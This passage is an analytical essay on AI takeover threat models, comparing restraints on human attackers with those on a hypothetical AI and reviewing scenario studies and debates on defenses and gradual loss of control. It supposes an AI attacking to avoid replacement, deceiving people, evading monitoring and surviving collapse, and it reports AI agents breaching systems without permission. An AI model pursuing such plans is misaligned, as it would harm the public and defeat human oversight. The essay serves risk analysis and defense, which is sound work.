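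Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attackers who put effort into each victim must first find the profitable ones. If one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

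The other obstacle is turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices, and accomplices are scarcer than stolen passwords. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

This explains well why ordinary criminals leave so many weak systems alone. It explains little about states or sects, because the model excludes attackers who want something other than money and those who persistently pursue one target. Even among criminals, the restraint was less durable than it seemed in 2011. Ransomware gangs got around the second obstacle by selling victims access to their own data and taking payment in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, put the total for 2023 at more than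 $1 billion. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim need targets whose value is visible and concentrated. Ransomware gangs choose their victims much as this predicts, and Change Healthcare was such a target.

AI could weaken the profit restraint further by making each attempt cheaper. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarizes a 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which argues that language models will make it worthwhile to attack thousands of little-used programs that human hackers ignore. For example, if one company in 200 pays a $50,000 ransom, the average attempt brings in $250. That would not cover a day of an expert's time, but it is more than the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run against the Zero Energy test network.

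### Speed, intensity and control

States can afford to attack without making a profit, but they have had trouble getting political results. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer attributes this to a trade-off among an attacker's goals of speed (a short time from the start of an operation to its effects), intensity (severe effects on many targets), and control (over the target systems and what happens to them).

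The trade-off arises because hackers depend on staying hidden inside systems that other people designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target and are more likely to make mistakes. If they enter more systems, somebody is more likely to discover them, and discovery usually ends the operation. If they want precise effects, they have to prepare longer and limit how far the attack spreads.

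Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical investigations. The clearest comparison is between NotPetya and its successor, BadRabbit. The same Russian military hackers, known as Sandworm, built both in 2017 from largely the same code.

| | NotPetya, June 2017 | BadRabbit, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | About 6 months | About 12 months |
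| How it spread | Automatically | Users had to install a fake software update |
| Reach | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and organizations in 65 countries | About 200 targets in four countries |
| Could victims recover their data? | No | Yes, in principle |

Sandworm's NotPetya attack was fast and intense, but the group lost control of it. Sandworm kept control of BadRabbit, but that attack took twice as long and did little damage. NotPetya lowered Ukraine's economic output that year by an estimated 0.5 percent, a substantial loss from one program. Ukraine still kept the pro-European policy that Russia had been trying to reverse.

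Later events fit the theory fairly well. In December 2023, Russian hackers knocked out service at Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company with about 24 million subscribers, and it took days to recover. The attack was intense but slow to prepare. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been in the network since at least May. The attack made little visible difference to the war.

Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and Russia may have meant some of them as tests or warnings, though Maschmeyer considers both possibilities and finds little evidence for either. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he judges such operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) maintains in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that they become less effective as the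 attacker's goals become more important and urgent. His later book, reviewed by Ewbank (2025), extends the argument to Cold War covert action and concludes that cyber operations face even tighter constraints.

If this is right, the trade-off between speed and precision does little to prevent breaches but seriously hinders lasting control, which is one of an attacker's most important goals. However, the trade-off only holds when all else is equal. Better tools can make an attacker both faster and more precise, although with any given set of tools it still has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

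### A sect that had money and time

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, wanted to kill large numbers of people and spent years preparing to do so. In 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect.

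Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed, while its chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes the main observations of a CNAS study, several of which concern the sect's organization. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept the programs secret but cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. The hierarchy supplied money and approval quickly, but it left decisions to people with poor judgment. Accidents recurred. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who disagreed, which probably made their decisions worse.

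The Japanese police also did poorly. They had evidence that the sect was making chemical weapons, according to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Although Japan's institutions were far from an optimal defense, occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the sect's work.

Aum therefore supports the first premise of the low-bar argument and shows that a determined attacker can fall short for internal reasons. However, Aum is only one group, and it persisted through repeated failures until it had a weapon that killed people. Yuki and colleagues advise treating such failures as a warning that success may follow.

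### Fear of retaliation

Large states have far more money and expertise than Aum, and several could do much more damage to their rivals than they have done. They hold back partly because their rivals could retaliate, and partly because they use the same software, banks and shipping companies as the countries they might attack. NotPetya reached Russia's state oil company, and about 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

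It is hard to measure how much these fears matter, because deterred attacks never happen. China may have left Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities unused out of fear, or it may be saving that access for a war. Deterrence did not prevent NotPetya. The United States responded with sanctions and, three years after the attack, charged six Russian officers, which was a mild penalty for $10 billion in damage. A government that expects this kind of response has little reason to avoid moderate disruption. It has much more reason to avoid an attack that kills thousands of people, since the victim might retaliate with missiles.

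Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States did not gain control of the world even from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had perhaps 50 bombs in 1948, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and Americans wanted their soldiers home. The nuclear monopoly was not a decisive advantage, because the United States could have destroyed cities much more easily than it could have governed them.

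### What terrorists want and what they get

Many attackers have never wanted to rule the world. Terrorist groups more often want a foreign army to leave, or a state of their own. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examines how often such groups achieve their goals. It covers all 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. Abrahms took the groups' 42 policy goals from standard descriptions of them, then rated each outcome as a total, partial or limited success, or no success.

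The groups achieved three of their 42 goals, or 7 percent. According to the Jerusalem Post, the Lebanese group Hezbollah achieved two by driving out international peacekeepers and later Israeli forces, and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third by winning control of parts of Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, which leaves two lasting successes. Groups that mainly attacked civilians never achieved their goals. Territorial goals were easier to achieve than ideological ones, so groups succeeded less often when their ambitions were larger.

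The 7 percent success rate depends heavily on how Abrahms coded the cases. He counted limited successes as failures, including al-Qaeda's partial progress in getting American forces out of the Persian Gulf, and left out intermediate gains such as publicity and recruits. His choice of groups may matter even more. A group that won and gave up violence before 2001 would not be on the official list he used, which makes terrorism look less effective. He chose that list to avoid the opposite mistake of picking famous victories.

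Robert Pape, another political scientist, had found that six of 11 suicide terrorism campaigns preceded significant policy changes. Abrahms objected that Pape counted minor concessions as victories and that ten of the 11 campaigns targeted the same three countries. *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that a third political scientist, Peter Krause, found that the rival estimates come much closer together once they use the same measure of success and account for how each study chose its cases.

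Krause also made a deeper criticism, that groups may turn to terrorism mainly against governments that would refuse their demands anyway. If so, the governments' stubbornness explains the failures, rather than the tactic. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, Abrahms answered that studies of other samples had found even lower success rates. Those findings help answer the charge of a biased sample but do not establish what causes the failures.

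For the low-bar argument, the cause matters less than the kind of attacker. These groups hurt people in the hope that a government would give in, so they could succeed only if the government chose to cooperate. An adversary that took control directly would not need that cooperation. The record is good evidence that frightening a society rarely gives an attacker power over it, but weaker evidence about attempts to take power by other means, such as defeating an army, which is how Hayat Tahrir al-Sham won in Syria.

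### The delay of 2026

All of these explanations come from a period when attackers had human abilities. 2026 was a small test of how quickly attackers respond when their tools improve. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers were soon repairing flaws at record rates, but Martin reported on September 22 that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, and on November 3 that experts still had not, when the developers of the Linux operating system had just fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month.

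Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The rise apparently began around the time of the first reassuring report and was probably well under way by the second.

The announcements may describe different things. Experts had been looking for a rise in exploited software flaws to match the surge in discoveries. The NCSC was counting attacks that used AI, and found none of the weaknesses involved were new. Some attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have tried anyway. A set of programs built for authorized testing spread that autumn, and attackers combined them with cheap AI models. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

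In either case, a few quiet months were poor evidence of safety. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that attackers will never adopt a new tool or that they will adopt it after an average delay of six months, with the same chance of starting at any time. Three months without attacks raise the probability of "never" from 50 percent to only 62 percent. If officials need two months to notice a rise, they have information about only the first of those three months, and the probability is just 54 percent. With no reporting delay, two quiet years would raise it to 98 percent.

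Decades without a human takeover of the world are meaningful evidence about human attackers, but much weaker evidence about an attacker with new abilities, because the relevant period without a takeover begins only when those abilities arrive. The record is also biased, because a successful takeover might happen only once and leave nobody free to study it, so any society that can still ask the question will find no examples.

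### Would the same restraints hold back an AI?

Human attackers have faced several restraints at once. Cheap, capable AI labor could weaken some of them together, especially cost, limited skill and small numbers. Others depend more on who controls computers, power plants and people.

**Cost.** An AI system seeking control would not need each attack to pay for itself, so it could exploit the weak systems that criminals ignore. Its running costs might also be low, particularly if it stole computing power. But just as Herley's criminals have trouble turning access into money, the AI would have trouble turning access into power over people and machines. Breaking into 10,000 accounting departments would not give it control of an army. Falling costs also help defenders. A British government project that used AI to search its own networks found hundreds of potential security problems, and the NCSC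 expects defenders to keep a structural advantage if they invest. Cost could still make a takeover harder, though it probably won't limit AI breaches for long.

**Skill.** Aum had to choose between keeping its secret and bringing in experts. A capable AI system would not face this choice, since every copy would have expertise in many fields. The Zero Energy results show that hacking skill, at least, is no longer scarce. Other skills may be harder to acquire without practice. As Chismon observed, AI does well where success is easy to recognize, but nobody can rehearse taking over a country and see what went wrong. Laboratory and factory work can also fail because of small errors that written instructions do not mention, as Aum's repeated accidents suggest.

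Herley noted that even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one by two billion internet users, so most people could never get an attacker's full attention. The 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's estimate would provide one for every seven of those users, removing one of the main reasons careless people so often escape harm. Yet the copies need computers, most of them in data centers whose owners can see what they are paying for. An attack on millions of people at once is also conspicuous and gives those not yet hit a reason to prepare.

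Human conspiracies are hard to keep secret because they have to hold meetings, send messages and recruit people. One AI system could do much of the planning by itself, and its copies would start out knowing the same things. However, the NCSC describes current AI attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, partly because they search so exhaustively, and warns that later versions may be quieter. A plan that involved the physical world would probably still need technicians, landlords and couriers, any of whom could call the police.

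The need for loyal followers has limited human tyrants more than computer security has. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall or change sides. Copies of one AI system might all want the same thing and have no families to protect or reason to accept bribes. An army of obedient machines would also remove this check on human coup leaders. The best reason to expect disloyalty is that people can study an AI in ways they cannot study a soldier. If investigators captured one copy, they could question it thousands of times under different conditions, and what they learned might apply to all the others. Copies given different tasks and information could also come to disagree. Of all the restraints on attackers, this one seems most likely to weaken, provided that every copy of the AI has the same goals.

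**Fear of retaliation.** An AI system has no cities to bomb, cannot go to prison, and might have copies in a dozen countries. It could also make its attack look like the work of a human government. However, its owners could switch off or retrain the copies they found, which might hurt the AI more than any sanction could hurt Russia. Whether this threat would deter the AI depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. If a successful takeover is worth 100 points to the AI, failure is worth 0, and being left alone is worth 30, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If it expects a newer model to replace it next month, being left alone may be worth only 2 points, and a 3 percent chance would be enough. Deterrence might therefore fail against a weak AI with little to lose, though such an AI's attack would also be the most likely to fail and give people a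 warning.

One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that an AI that destroyed the human economy would lose its own electricity, perhaps within days or weeks. The best reply is that a few machines with their own solar panels could keep some chips running while robots scavenged parts and slowly built more. A skilled engineer could rewire the panels to work without the grid.

A small group of scavenging robots might let an AI survive a collapse, but they could not easily defeat people who were still organized and looking for them. An AI could more realistically get around the restraint by leaving the economy running and gaining control of the people who run it, through pay, deception or threats, much as the American occupiers governed Japan through its existing ministries. The AI would then depend on human cooperation for years, which would give people many chances to notice and refuse. This restraint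 is strong today because so much essential work still needs people, and it will weaken as companies replace them with machines.

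## Scenario studies of AI against humanity

Breaches, blackouts and wars each resemble only part of an AI takeover. Nobody has seen an AI system attempt a full one, so some researchers write out an attempt step by step and look for where it would fail. Critics' replies to these scenarios are often as useful as the scenarios themselves.

### RAND's search for an extinction plan

RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and human extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team tried to disprove their own starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread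 out.

The team studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would have that goal. They excluded catastrophes that left survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's verdicts on three threats.

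| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Some people would survive even if every warhead were used |
| Engineered diseases | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases | Yes, in principle | An attacker would have to hide production on a huge scale |

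The third result potentially disproves the team's hypothesis, although the study could not say how AI would help bring such heating about. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The goal of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

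Vermeer writes that an AI missing any of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Causing extinction would therefore be very hard but not impossible.

If each of the four had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of having all four would be 6 percent. The true figure could be much closer to 50 percent, because an AI that is good at deceiving people could use that skill to get control of machines.

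### Control without extinction

Critics from a group that works on existential risk replied that RAND had studied the wrong outcome, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One reader defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately chosen a narrower question and that the critics were changing it.

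The critics' question is more relevant than RAND's to the low-bar argument, which is about lasting control. Their example of the Netherlands is weaker than it looks, because the German army had already invaded and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. A country can surrender after few deaths, but control over it may not last while stronger countries remain free.

Controlling humanity is still easier than causing its extinction in one respect, because an AI that keeps people working for it does not need the ability to operate without human maintainers, the fourth item on RAND's list.

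### The limits of scenarios

The same critics asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that researchers chose to examine. Every scenario study has this problem. Suppose an attacker could try 30 independent plans, each with a 2 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 45 percent. If researchers prove that three cannot work, the chance falls only to 42 percent.

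Scenarios are more useful for finding a step that many plans share. If all 30 plans need a power supply that runs without people, and no such supply exists, they all fail, and so would any plan nobody has thought of that needs one. RAND's list of four requirements is therefore probably more valuable than its verdicts on the three threats.

Working through a scenario can also reveal dependencies that a list of weaknesses would miss. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

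A scenario cannot show how likely its outcome is. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to happen, because every detail has to come true. Vermeer's team was also skeptical of numerical forecasts of the risk of extinction from AI, which often fall between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, and doubted that they helped policymakers.

The low-bar argument depends less on plans that nobody has imagined than the usual case for AI risk does. A superintelligence might well find a better way to win than any human can think of, but the argument requires only an adequate plan. If competent people try to write one and keep finding gaps, that is evidence against the argument, but only modest evidence, because anyone who filled the gaps would have good reason not to publish.

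### Would defenses improve too?

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI system that has won the trust of governments and companies kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the story for the sake of argument. He objected to this ending because the scenario has cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, yet leaves everyone's defenses roughly where they started. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

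His estimates for disease show how such defenses might combine. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne infections to a quarter, and instant alerts to infected people might cut it to a third of what remained. Generally boosting people's immunity could then lower the remainder by a third. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this would be just enough to stop measles. But if cleaner air only halved transmission, the total reduction would be ninefold and measles would still spread.

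Buterin also expects AI to favor defenders in computer security eventually, because software companies will be able to find the flaws in their products before releasing them. He suggests countering manipulation with AI advisers loyal to their individual users. Politicians, officials and programmers would need them most urgently.

Buterin argued that his defenses could deter an AI without guaranteeing victory, because an AI with a comfortable position in the world might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part. The defenses work only if the attacker does not already run every country's security forces, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves.

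Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI and a rival company could foil any particular plan, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But he expected no such rival to exist, because the leading AI companies would merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. He thought the AI systems that people relied on to build defenses would therefore also be planning the attack, and could fund many impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop them.

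He also doubted that a more careful company could keep up, because he thought making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months and feared a six-month lead would be decisive. Even good defenses might not be enough, since France could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI at the research organization Forethought, suggested that a company could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately asking human experts for theirs. It would be suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo replied that an AI's omissions would be easy to excuse, as OpenAI's are. Outside experts could list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and the company would probably not be carrying out the best ones, but few people would conclude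 that it was plotting to take over.

Another commenter worried that several hostile AI systems would cooperate and share what they gained. Davidson asked why one of them would not betray the others to humans for a reward. This might work, but people would have to make an offer the AI could trust, and it is not clear that they would.

Most of this disagreement is about how many independent developers there will be, and whether at least one will have an AI it can trust. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have models that can take over simulated company networks, and the British government has used AI to find problems in its own networks, so attackers are not the only ones with the technology. But the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems show that a developer cannot always trust its own AI.

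Kokotajlo's answers do little to support the low-bar argument, because they depend on AI systems being far ahead of everyone else. A system of roughly human ability would not have that lead. It could not count on controlling every laboratory that develops defenses, and stronger systems might soon be working against it.

### Doing it right the first time

A weaker AI would also be attempting something nobody has done before. A computational physicist who is skeptical of AI doom argues that intelligence cannot replace experiment. Solving the basic equation of quantum physics exactly for even a few atoms would take more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and test them against experiments. Other problems are hard because information is missing, not computing power. For example, even a genius could not reliably guess someone's password on the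 first try from their chat messages.

The physicist believes that every plan for world domination would include steps of this kind, so an AI would have to run experiments, which would take time, cause mistakes and leave traces. If a plan needs 30 experiments, each with a 5 percent chance of attracting attention, it has a 21 percent chance of staying secret. If better simulations cut the number of experiments to ten, the chance rises to 60 percent.

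The physicist also expects some AI systems to attack too early, before stronger ones replace them, which would give people a warning. One reader objected that the warning might make no difference, because people would have too little time to stop the stronger systems if they were hostile and would be safe anyway if they were friendly. The objection leaves out the case in which people can still influence how the next system turns out. Even then, Britain's repeated delays during COVID-19 are a reason to doubt that one warning would be enough.

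A better objection is that companies will pay for much of the practice, since, as another reader observed, the skills needed for a takeover overlap heavily with those needed to run a multinational company, such as planning, persuasion and protecting computer networks. But no company will pay for an AI to practice holding a country against that country's army, and a plan for lasting control might depend on being able to do so.

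In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities they would need to escape human control. Axios repeated this in September in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explaining that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, but also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. The February judgment came before the agents' attacks that summer and the Zero Energy results, so it may already understate some of these abilities, especially hacking.

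### Control that people give away

An AI that is good at ordinary jobs may not need to attack. An essay on voluntary handover published by MIRI, which represents its author's views rather than the institute's, argues that competition will push people to give up control. It describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. One firm has a team that checks every recommendation, and the other simply follows them. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

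Taking control back from AI would also be hard. If AI lets a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week. According to the essay, people probably could not agree on a large shutdown even if experts called for one. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honor. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

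The Edison story is a poor guide to an emergency because nobody was in danger. People have made far greater sacrifices when they believed in a threat, as they did during the 2020 lockdowns. But they would first have to agree that the AI was a threat, and that same AI might be advising them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A brilliant system that can only write drafts for a person to approve has little power. People can limit a system's power through familiar methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that careless companies will win. Among self-driving car companies, Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

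Car crashes are easy to see, however, and investigators can usually work out what caused them, whereas an investment firm that trusts its AI blindly might see only profits for years. The AI breaches of 2026 also count against this view, because OpenAI's agents entered the Australian Medicare portal without anyone giving them permission, though they did not gain lasting power from it.

Bengio and colleagues apply the distinction between capability and power by identifying three features of an AI system's job that affect the danger: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that manages cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Companies can restrict access and permissions, but Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may discourage them from doing so when the restrictions are costly.

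People might not notice that they were losing control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon studied this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes three ways humans could lose their say. Automation can remove them from a decision, AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides, or an AI can choose which options humans see.

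Suppose a committee of nine people decides by majority vote and replaces its members with AI systems one at a time. After four replacements, the five remaining people can still win any vote if they agree, but the fifth replacement leaves four people who can't win a vote on their own, even though it looked no different from the others. An AI that picks which three of 50 possible options the committee considers could have much the same influence without having a vote.

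Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate could be a warning sign, but it could also mean the AI is making fewer mistakes. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model would affect human decisions. The timing of the audits matters because people who have depended on AI for years may no longer have the skills to take over again.

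If people voluntarily handed control to an AI, it would not have to get past guards, firewalls or armies, because it would already have legitimate access. This route differs from the one in the low-bar argument and is probably slower. The AI would have to be useful and appear trustworthy for years, during which people could still limit its permissions, so the limits people set today matter more here than their ability to win a sudden fight.

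### How ready are societies?

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to focus on resilience because it would help under many forecasts. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this could create single points of failure. Buterin similarly wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is practical, but points out that societies catch murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armor. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

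An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* rightly objects that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Some measures, however, both build resilience and help prevent extinction. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving the monitoring of pandemics, all of which would make extinction harder to cause, whether or not AI was involved.

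Little is known about how well societies would cope. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is almost no evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI.

Spending on societal resilience is also lower than investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants totaling up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that money also has to cover other causes. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the same incentive problem that weakens private cybersecurity, since most of the benefits of resilience go to people other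 than those who fund it.

Better measurement would help governments decide where to spend. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, proposed in 2025, would use indicators to compare how vulnerable countries are to harm from AI, how well they could cope with it, and how well they could adapt afterwards. A developer or government could then consider where people will use an AI system as well as the system itself.

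Such indicators could mislead, as preparedness scores did in the pandemic, when the country with the highest score did badly. They would need to measure what institutions do under pressure as well as what they own. CISA's paired test in 2026 is a good model because it compared how two security teams responded to similar attacks. A country could run similar unannounced tests with AI attackers on its institutions, including hospitals, utilities and emergency services.
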